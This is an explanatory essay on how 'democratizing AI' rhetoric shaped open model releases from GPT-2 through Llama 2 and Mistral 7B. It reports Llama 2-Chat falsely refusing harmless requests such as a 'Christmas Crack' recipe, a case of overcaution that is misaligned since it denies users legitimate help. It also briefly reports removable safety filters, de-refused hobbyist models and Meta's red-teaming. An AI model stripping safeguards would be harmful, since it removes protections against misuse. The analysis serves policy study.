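# How the language of democratizing AI shaped the release of open models after 2023

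## What "democratizing AI" means and how models were released before 2023

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2023, many of the companies and hobbyists who publish such models have said they are democratizing AI, or taking control of it away from the few leading laboratories, which keep most of their models private. Both the phrase and the debate over how freely developers should release models predate 2023. Four releases between 2019 and 2022 show what developers thought they owed the public before the debate intensified, and provide a baseline for judging later changes.

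### What a developer publishes

A language model predicts text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a mass of example text. Training is the expensive part. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model with 176 billion parameters on 1.6 terabytes of text, which took 384 specialised processors about three and a half months. The trained model is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run.

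A model fresh from this training is called a base model, and it continues text rather than following instructions. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reported that its base model, when given an instruction, tended to write a dialogue beginning with that instruction instead of carrying it out. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning takes much less training than building the base model. The BLOOM base model was trained on 366 billion tokens; its fine-tuned version was trained on 13 billion more, and performance levelled off after one to six billion. Safety tuning is fine-tuning meant to teach a model to refuse or handle carefully the requests its developer judges harmful. Because it only adjusts the weights, anyone who has the weights can adjust them again.

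Developers usually release the files with a model card and a licence that sets the legal terms. The model card describes the model's intended uses, limits, tests and licence. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use, while a use-restricted licence prohibits certain uses. "Open source AI" is a stricter, disputed term that usually also requires the code, information about the training data and a licence without limits on use.

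Developers cannot withdraw a model's weights once strangers have copied them. If they instead keep the model on their own servers, they can monitor how people use it, limit that use, or switch the model off. Meta, for example, withdrew the public demo of its Galactica language model within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. The legal permission to use a model can also be irrevocable, as is the copyright grant in the licence that BigScience (2022), the group behind BLOOM, wrote for its model. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but there is no obvious way to exercise that right over a file on someone else's disk.

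### Four meanings of one word

Use, development, profits and governance are the four things that Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found AI companies promising to democratize.

Democratizing use means making AI easier for many people to use. Microsoft promised this in 2016 when it spoke of taking AI "from the ivory towers", and a company can do it by offering a cheap chatbot without publishing the model's weights. People can also benefit from an AI system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain from running it, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. Researchers could use it under controlled conditions, and everyone could still have the medicines.

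Democratizing development means helping more people design and build AI. Its advocates expect faster progress, products that serve people a narrow group of developers would overlook, and more outsiders checking models for flaws. Ways to involve more people include sharing model weights, lending computing power, coordinating large volunteer projects, teaching, and making tools that need no programming.

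Democratizing profits means spreading the money AI earns. Proposals range from taxation to a "Windfall Clause", under which a firm binds itself to donate part of its profits if they ever exceed a large fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1 per cent.

Democratizing governance means giving the people whom AI affects a say in how developers build, use and share it, for instance through legislation or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Seger and colleagues rank it above democratizing use, development and profits because it concerns who makes decisions about AI, while the other three concern access. If the public decided through a fair process to restrict a model, the restriction would be democratic even though it would limit both use and development. Seger and colleagues advise people who only mean "make available to everyone" to say "broad accessibility".

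Suppose a company trains a text model and puts the weights on a public website, free of charge. More people can then use the model, provided they have a good enough computer or the money to rent one. Outsiders can also do some of the development. A university group can study the model for flaws and fine-tune it for a language the company neglected, but it had no say in what went into the model and cannot repeat the original training without the data and hundreds of processors. Others may profit by selling products built on the model if the licence allows it, but the licence does not oblige the company to share its own earnings. Governance stays with the company, which alone decided to make the model public, on which day, after which tests and on what terms. The release cannot be reversed later, because nobody can recall the copies.

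Publishing a model does take power away from its developer, because each person who downloads it decides how to use it, whereas a developer who approves users one by one keeps making the important decisions. But many private choices do not add up to a public one, and people harmed by someone else's choice still have no say in it. Withholding a model is no more democratic by this standard, since one organisation makes the decision either way.

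People who talk about democratizing AI seldom say which meaning they intend. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of how research papers use the word, found that 59 per cent did not say how the democratizing would happen and 75 per cent did not say what it was for. When papers did give a goal, it was mostly access and use. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argued that the word should carry its political meaning. It offered as first steps Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which are public consultations rather than model releases.

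### A scale from closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) introduced the usual vocabulary for degrees of openness. Irene Solaiman had worked on release policy at OpenAI and was by then at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. The paper sorts the systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
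| Gradual or staged | Larger versions or wider access step by step, with time for study in between | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Access for the user's own programs, which the developer can log and limit | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

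Towards the open end of the scale, outsiders can audit and study a system better, but the developer has less control over risks. Solaiman treats gating, the vetting of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule rather than an amount of access. GPT-2 is classed as staged because of how it was released, though anyone can download it today.

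### GPT-2: nine months of delay

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters, and called the decision an experiment that it was not sure was right. It gave no timetable for releasing the rest but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In a May update, OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and introduced the term "staged release", which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to assess the models and the effects of releasing them. MIT Technology Review described the May release as a revision of the company's stance. OpenAI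 released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

In the months between releases, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to GPT-2 under legal agreements. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the May version to 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate the company judged too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse but conceded that some could have escaped its notice.

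OpenAI also gave heavy weight to the ability of others to replicate GPT-2. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. In the company's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that determined actors could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released anything. This is an early form of the argument from marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

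Outsiders were divided over OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether the decision was correct but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without providing evidence. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, called for the model's release. Several other developers nonetheless followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their GROVER model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released its own text generator only in a size that matched what was already public. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey from Stanford University, included a proposal for a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors need not fear losing access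 for unflattering results.

In Solaiman's timeline, language models after GPT-2 tend to have closed or limited access, especially powerful ones from large companies. The open models are mostly those with fewer than six billion parameters or those from small organisations founded on the principle of openness.

### OPT: democratizing by application form

On 3 May 2022, Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, introduced a model with 175 billion parameters, built to match GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through a paid service. Smaller versions, eventually with up to 66 billion parameters, were free to download. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for access to the largest version, and the licence ruled out commercial use.

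Staff screened each request by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reported that by late July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access and Meta had admitted 668 entities in 49 countries. "Democratizing access" therefore meant democratizing development, mainly by letting outsiders with credentials study the model. Meta also used the language of governance when it hoped to "increase the diversity of voices" on the ethics of such systems, but it chose whose voices to include.

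The OPT team reported that its largest model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM in its tests. Zhang and colleagues listed more than a dozen published methods for reducing the problem but chose not to apply any, saying their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. They called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". In place of safety tuning, the largest model had restricted access and the licence, while the smaller models had only the licence.

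### BLOOM: rules written into the licence

BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated with French public computing time, released BLOOM in July 2022 "as a step towards democratizing this powerful technology". Of the four, BLOOM had the best claim to the word. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed directly. Thirty working groups handled everything from the choice of data to the model card, under an ethical charter that participants had drafted together. The model covers 46 human languages. BigScience fully democratized development and shared some governance among its participants. Seger and colleagues note that people who volunteer for participatory schemes have only a weak claim to represent everyone else, and this also applies to BigScience's researchers.

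BigScience used a legal safeguard based on *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposed that developers write enforceable conditions of use into their licences. These became known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The paper argued that such licences could "help democratize the definition of responsible use" by letting developers and others with a stake in a system set conditions according to their own views. In this further sense, democratizing means spreading rule-making from governments and large companies to whoever owns a model, though the people subject to the rules still do not write them.

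BigScience's licence for BLOOM forbids 13 kinds of use. Among other things, users may not use the model to break the law, exploit minors, impersonate others, give medical advice, make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, or publish generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. The restrictions apply to the weights and to any models derived from them, including models trained on BLOOM's output, but not to the code, which is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the restrictions as binding terms.

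The licence drew objections early. When yjernite invited comments on behalf of BigScience in the public thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a user raised "a serious concern" about the clause on labelling machine-written text. Enforcement was a deeper problem. Solaiman pointed out that a licensor cannot fully monitor how people use a downloaded model, and that going to court takes time and money. This type of licence spread nonetheless. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that the RAIL group adapted the terms to any kind of model under the name OpenRAIL-M, where "open" means free access, reuse and redistribution.

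### Stable Diffusion: everything, within weeks

Stability AI, a start-up, used a variant of that licence for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. In August 2022 the company first gave the weights to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, while more than 10,000 testers made 1.7 million images a day on a hosted version. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* promised a public release soon. It said that researchers, and then the public, could use the model under many conditions, "democratizing image generation", because it ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

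That release came on 22 August. Solaiman writes that the weights had leaked 12 days after the first hosted access, which she thinks shows how easily a staged release can fail. She estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* calls the model's licence permissive because it allows commercial use. By the definitions above, the licence is use-restricted, because every copy must carry its conditions on use. The company also shipped a safety classifier, a separate program that removes certain images after the model has made them, and told users that they could "readily" adjust its settings. According to Solaiman, the classifier mostly stopped sexual images and let violence and gore through. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the developer Willison (2022) saw one crucial difference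 from OpenAI's image model DALL-E, which was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". ETCentric, however, reported unease about fake pictures of public figures.

Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive, gave two reasons for openness, both quoted by Seger and colleagues. He argued that people everywhere need to build the technology for themselves, because nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese", and that it would be unwise to have "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". The first is a good argument about development, since people can adapt a model on a local machine without asking anybody. The second is about governance, and it supports his conclusion less easily. Mostaque was defending a decision to spread control over AI that an unelected company had itself made. As Seger and colleagues observe,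 he was not saying who ought to make such a weighty decision, or how.

The release of Stable Diffusion also made other developers' restraint less effective. Google researchers had published a technique for cloning styles in generated images but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Eleven days later, one person had the technique working on Stable Diffusion and then published the code.

### What would count as a changed norm

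A release norm is a shared expectation of what a responsible developer does when publishing a model. For a norm to exist, several independent developers must follow the same practice, and a developer who departs from it must face criticism or feel the need to explain. By that test, the norms of 2022 were weak. No standards body existed, and the four developers had chosen four different arrangements. But all four did something to make the weights harder to misuse, and gave public reasons for it.

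There was hardly any norm of safety tuning before 2023, because OpenAI, Meta, BigScience and Stability AI did not rely on training their models to refuse requests. OpenAI delayed release, Meta required an application, BigScience used a contract, and Stability AI used a contract and a filter that users could remove. Users and critics might come to expect developers to safety-tune a model and publish test results in its model card before releasing the weights. Or it might become normal for developers to publish models that follow instructions well and rarely refuse, and to present the lack of refusals as a merit.

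In licensing, the large releases of 2022 came with conditions: no commercial use for OPT, lists of forbidden uses for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. The norm will have changed if leading developers put MIT or Apache terms on their strongest open models and it is the restrictions that need defending. (By 2025 RAIL licences covered 12.1 per cent of models, against 61.5 per cent under open source licences, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), but one year's shares cannot show a trend.)

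A preview should count as staged release only if a bad finding could have stopped the next step. OpenAI said in August 2019 that a partner's results or malicious use might change its plans for the full model, whereas Stability AI announced the public release before the researchers had begun their work. Restricting access to downloadable weights was unreliable in any case. Meta's LLaMA model leaked about a week after its restricted release in early 2023. Staged release will have died out if developers routinely publish full weights on the day of announcement with no outside check beforehand, and it will have grown stronger if they test for misuse first and sometimes hold a model back.

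Even a clear change in how models were released would not prove that talk of democratization caused it. Cheaper training, competition and the ease of replication all push developers towards openness regardless of rhetoric. The evidence that the language mattered is stronger where a developer cites democratization as the reason for a particular choice, such as dropping a restriction from a licence, and stronger still where that choice went against the developer's commercial interest.

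## LLaMA and Llama 2: from vetted researchers to public download

In February 2023, Meta vetted each researcher who wanted LLaMA, its newest language model. In July, it let almost anyone download Llama 2, and most companies could build products on it. Meta described both releases as democratizing access, so that language alone cannot explain why the terms changed.

### LLaMA: small models for approved researchers

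LLaMA was a family of four base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), presented smaller models as "further democratizing access" for researchers without large amounts of computing power.

Research before LLaMA had looked for the model size that gives the best results for a fixed training budget. But a developer trains a model once, while users run it many times, so Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on more text, which can cost less in the long run. In *LLaMA*, they reported that their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. They expected it to "help democratize the access and study of LLMs" because it could run on a single graphics processor. Most outsiders still could not train such a model, since training the largest LLaMA took about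 three weeks on 2,048 processors.

This was democratization of development, but only for researchers. Meta considered applications from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta was stricter than it had been with OPT in one respect, since every size of LLaMA required approval, not only the largest.

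The application form and the licence were also the main safeguards. Meta had not trained LLaMA to follow instructions or refuse them. In the model card, Meta warned against building applications on the model "without further risk evaluation and mitigation".

### The leak

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread by torrent, a form of file sharing in which users' computers send pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's project page.

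Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. According to Fortune (2023), Meta also said it would continue its open research.

Meanwhile, Meta turned to copyright. It asked Hugging Face to take down a copy, and osanseviero, a staff member there, invited Meta in *Legal issue(s)* to discuss the request in public "for accountability and transparency". On 20 March, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) asked GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to remove a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, including the original and its copies. Such notices made the weights harder to find on reputable websites, but could not remove them from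 torrents or from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". The public still had little access, he said, while every malicious actor who looked for the model could get it. Researchers still had to wait for approval unless they ignored the licence.

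That is a strong objection to how Meta restricted LLaMA, but a weaker one to restricting access in general. Meta gave the complete files to many recipients, any of whom could pass them on, whereas a company that hosts its model doesn't give users the files. After Stable Diffusion, LLaMA was the second recent reason to doubt that a downloadable model would stay with the people its developer had approved.

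Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, read the episode as a warning about the direction of the field. He wrote in his newsletter that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely distributed model meant "rolling the dice" on someone discovering a dangerous ability. He saw a "race to the bottom" from maximal control to maximal diffusion, and thought Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from competitors. Anthropic sold access to a closed model, so Clark had an interest in the argument too. Fortune reported that some advocates of open research were more hopeful and expected the leak to push developers to build safeguards.

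### "We have no moat"

The leak helped independent developers, and the best-known account of what they did with it is a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated there in early April. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the memo's author the next day. Patel and Ahmad stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

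Sernau's evidence was a timeline of outside developers' progress. Nine days after the leak, a developer ran LLaMA, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer. A day later Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version that followed instructions, and another developer showed how to do similar fine-tuning within hours on one gaming graphics card. By 18 March the model ran at a practical speed on a MacBook. Sernau estimated that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

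Sernau concluded that the problem of responsible release had been "obviated" rather than solved. Whole websites already offered image models with no restrictions, and he expected text models to follow. He argued that if anyone with bad intentions could pick up a free model, the tight control that Google and OpenAI kept over theirs was "a fiction". He also thought customers would not pay for a restricted product when an unrestricted one was as good. In his view, the "one clear winner" was Meta, which had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" because outsiders were building on its architecture, and could put their improvements into its own products. He advised Google to start publishing the weights of some small models.

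This applies the argument from marginal risk to business strategy. Sernau made no appeal to democracy and did not need one, since owning the platform others build on was reason enough to publish. Any account of why Meta became more open has to address that motive, whether or not anyone at Meta read the memo.

Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the memo the most interesting piece of writing on language models he had seen in a while. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, according to *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*. Sernau had been too optimistic about the quality of the open models. In July, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Llama 2* that Alpaca and similar models still fell short of closed products. Their own best model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a test of knowledge across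 many subjects, while OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4. On a programming test, the scores were 29.9 and 67.0.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican member of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, which Hawley (2023) published on his website, they called the leak regrettable but predictable and wrote that Meta appeared to have failed to carry out "any meaningful risk assessment" before the release.

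The senators complained that the model itself refused too little. Asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT declined, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a base model offered for study. But that distinction mattered less once the weights were public, since the people downloading them were not all researchers. The senators also found little in the model card and the paper about testing or steps to prevent abuse, apart from measurements of bias. They noted that OpenAI had published more about the risks of GPT-4, a model it kept closed.

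They asked Meta nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked what the company had done to assess the chance of a leak, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and whether it had trained the model to prevent fraud or self-harm. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead, and whether it had a policy for deciding that a model was too capable to publish. The last two questions concerned an older worry about the company, its handling of Facebook and Instagram users' personal data.

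Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that concentrating AI expertise "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms" and that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws. They did not oppose open models in general, but they held that Meta owed the public evidence that it had taken precautions. According to VentureBeat, experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, though he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach".

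Safety tuning was hardly a norm for open models before 2023, but by June of that year two senators from opposing parties treated its absence as a fault. They took their standard from ChatGPT, a closed product that had made refusals familiar to the public, so talk of democratization had little to do with the expectation.

### Llama 2 and its supporters

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model and as Llama 2-Chat, a version fine-tuned for conversation. To download them, people had to give Meta their contact details and accept a licence, but they no longer had to be researchers. Meta counted more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

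Demand alone would have made vetting difficult to continue. Meta (2023) wrote in its announcement that the first LLaMA had drawn more than 100,000 requests for access, whereas OPT had drawn about 4,500 in its first months. Meta did not mention the leak as a reason for the change. It said that an open approach would spread economic benefits, and added "we believe it's safer", because a large community could test the models and find problems quickly. This is plausible for flaws that Meta could correct in a later version, but it does not help with copies already in circulation, as the senators had pointed out.

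Alongside the release, Meta published a three-sentence *Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI*. It said that open innovation "gives us all a stake in the AI development process" and that opening the models "will let everyone benefit". Meta listed about 100 signatories, among them professors in Kinshasa, Pretoria and São Paulo and the heads of African digital-rights groups. Seven worked for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others were executives at the chip makers NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which could expect to sell more hardware if more companies ran their own models. The "stake" was the ability to use and build on Llama, and nobody outside Meta gained a say in what the company would train or publish next. The statement's title referred only to "today's AI" and did not commit Meta to any approach for later models. Zuckerberg set out a longer case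 for open models a year later.

Touvron and colleagues argued more fully in the Llama 2 paper that collaboration with people beyond the large technology companies would make models better and safer, and they called it "the cornerstone for democratizing access to foundational models". They said openness would also decentralise expertise and let small businesses build products without paying for the original training, which had taken 3.3 million processor-hours. These claims concern use and development, though the team also promised wider economic growth, which touches on profits. On governance, they said only that academics, civil society, policymakers and industry must work together to expose risks.

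In one odder case, the paper uses the word when comparing two ways of networking processors. The team found that the cheaper one worked almost as well for up to 2,000 processors, "which makes pretraining even more democratizable", though few people own that many.

### Teaching Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Meta's team first asked annotators to write prompts likely to provoke an unsafe answer, and a safe answer to each, then fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of these examples. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared several of the model's answers to a prompt of this kind and chose the safest. The team used those choices to train a separate reward model to score answers for safety, and trained the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers.

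The team also used a technique called context distillation. They added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to prompts, collected the more careful answers this produced, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. Because this sometimes made good answers vague, the team kept a new answer only if the reward model scored it higher than the old one.

More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and staff from outside firms, then took part in red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Over several rounds, prompts that drew a violating answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. The testers also covered several kinds of weapon and called their findings on these "marginal". All the testing targeted answers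 in English, although some prompts were in other languages.

Human raters judged the models' answers to about 2,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety guidelines about as often as ChatGPT and the leading open models, or less often. Touvron and colleagues warned that the content standards they used probably favoured their own model. They also noted that the measure can favour short answers, which have less room for harm but are less useful. Falcon, another open model, did well partly because it tended to reply in one or two sentences.

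Automatic tests measured the effects of the training. The table gives the share of answers that a classifier judged toxic, and the share that were both truthful and informative on a test about common misconceptions.

| Size (billion parameters) | Toxic, base model | Toxic, chat model | Truthful, base model | Truthful, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.25% | 0.00% | 33.29% | 57.04% |
| 13 | 26.10% | 0.00% | 41.86% | 62.18% |
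| 34 (not released) | 21.19% | 0.02% | 43.45% | 67.20% |
| 70 | 24.60% | 0.01% | 50.18% | 64.14% |

Meta also published the base models, so each size was available with and without safety tuning. It had chosen not to filter their training text aggressively, partly so that people could adapt them to tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it told developers to add their own safeguards before using the models. The tuning protected ordinary users of the chat models from unpleasant answers, but it did much less to stop someone determined to misuse Llama 2.

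Meta's team had begun this work before the senators wrote, since the paper describes several months of red-teaming and the letter arrived only six weeks before the release. Meta also had commercial reasons to do the tuning. Touvron and colleagues observed that closed products owed much of their usability, as well as their safety, to heavy fine-tuning, and they hoped Llama 2-Chat could substitute for them.

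### Refusing harmless requests

Touvron and colleagues defined a false refusal as turning down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. To see how safety training affected false refusals, they kept the ordinary training data at about 900,000 examples and varied the safety data from none to about 100,000. With more safety data, the model handled dangerous prompts much better and its average helpfulness score stayed the same, but false refusals became more common.

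False refusals remained at about 0.05 per cent on ordinary requests, even when the model was trained on all the safety data. The rate was much higher on a set of 210 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. A word like "bomb" could trigger a refusal by itself. The average on ordinary requests didn't show this problem because few of them were close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

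Some refusals were intentional. In one answer written to train the model, the assistant declines a user's request for a brutal, foul-mouthed "roast" and suggests constructive feedback instead. Such a roast could hurt only the user who asked for it, and whether a model should write one is a question of taste as much as safety. Touvron and colleagues conceded that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far". Hobbyists soon began publishing altered Llama models that seldom refuse requests.

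Outside researchers found the same trade-off. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reported that models trained on more safety examples were more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. The study had to use a new set of examples because Meta had not released its own. Meta had described its method at length, but without the data, outsiders could not trace a particular bad refusal to its cause. This limited the community testing that Meta said would make the models safer. False refusals remained a problem after Llama 2, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a structural analysis of safety-tuning answers, still aimed to reduce them.

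### A licence for almost everyone

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the models for free. It dropped the earlier ban on commercial use but added conditions that protect Meta's position. Licensees may not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion.

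OpenUK (2023), a body representing Britain's open technology sector, described the clause as a cap at which a commercial licence becomes necessary. The wording is narrower, because it counts users only at the time of the release. A start-up that later grew past 700 million users would not need to ask Meta for permission, but a company already above that number in July 2023 would. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, read the condition as a way to exclude competitors. That reading fits the text, since a company's number of users does not show whether it will cause harm. Meta was itself an incumbent and kept the power to choose which others to admit, though it could argue that it was refusing to give incumbents a free model.

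The licence also incorporates Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids using the model for crime, harassment, malware, weapons development, military purposes, disinformation, spam or operating critical infrastructure. It also forbids passing off the model's output as human. As with BLOOM, anyone who distributes a derivative must pass the rules on, and the rules are just as hard to enforce. Meta can terminate the licence of a user who breaks them and asks the public to report violations.

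Weak enforcement extended beyond Meta. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that all ten leading developers it examined published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

Meta's use of the term "open source" for Llama 2 caused more argument than the licence's rules. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that the licence discriminated against particular users and fields of activity, which an open source licence may not do. It accepted that Meta might want to restrict competitors but asked it to stop using the term. It also argued that broad bans can block good uses, such as work on controlled substances or critical infrastructure. In *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source*, Vaughan-Nichols (2023)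 quoted a lawyer who wondered whether a mass email might count as spam, or critical reporting as defamation.

OpenUK nevertheless backed the release and asked whether the policy might guide future codes of conduct. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* kept the 700-million clause, the main point in dispute, but dropped the ban on improving other models from its list of conditions.

### The model Meta held back

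Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and reported its results, but did not release it. In a footnote, Touvron and colleagues explained that they were delaying the release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Unfinished safety testing held this model back, whereas it had not stopped Stability AI from previewing Stable Diffusion. Meta accepted the resulting gap in its range between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

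The delay did little to limit what the public could do. Meta released its largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on the first day, whereas OpenAI had worked up to the largest GPT-2 in stages. The 70-billion model beat the 34-billion one in every category of the paper's general benchmarks. Meta also withheld the 34-billion base model, but it published the more capable 70-billion base model, which had no safety tuning. It did not say how much red-teaming would be enough or involve an outside body in the decision.

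## Mistral 7B: a permissive licence and no safeguards

On 27 September 2023, ten weeks after Llama 2, the French start-up Mistral AI published its first language model by posting a magnet link on Twitter. A magnet link is a line of text that file-sharing software uses to find copies of a file on other people's computers. LLaMA had leaked over the same kind of network in March, but Mistral chose to release its model this way. Anyone could download it without filling in a form.

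Mistral's founders came from incumbent labs. Arthur Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix at Meta. They started the company in April 2023 and, as The Decoder reported, raised $105 million in June without a product. Their colleagues included Teven Le Scao, first author of the BLOOM paper, and Thibaut Lavril, second author of the LLaMA paper. The team therefore had first-hand knowledge of BLOOM's use-restricted licence and LLaMA's application form, but did not adopt either approach.

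Mistral 7B had 7.3 billion parameters and beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark Mistral AI ran. According to the company's release post, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the model came under the Apache 2.0 licence and "can be used without restrictions".

### An alternative to the "oligopoly"

Mistral explained its purpose in an essay published the same day, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). The company wanted to build "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly" and called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias". It compared open models to Linux and the software behind web browsers, and predicted that open models would soon outperform proprietary ones for most purposes.

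Neither launch post contains the word "democratize", but in a later account of its history Mistral AI describes its founders as "determined to democratize AI" by making it accessible and customizable and "returning control to users". In a December 2023 interview quoted by Contrary Research, Mensch spoke of an "open, responsible, and decentralized approach to technology".

The "users" who gain control are mostly software developers. Mistral objected in the launch essay that the provider of a closed model decides what the model will and won't write. An application developer who has the weights could set "the guardrails and the editorial tone they desire". This democratizes use and development, and it also moves some rule-making from the AI company to its customers. The people who use the finished application, or are affected by it, get no more say than before.

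The community had little to do with making the first model, which Mistral credited to three months' work by its own new team. The technical paper does not describe the text used to train the base model. Without this information, outsiders could adapt the weights but not reproduce them. As with Llama 2's unpublished safety data, the omission also limited the outside audits that Mistral cited as a benefit of open models.

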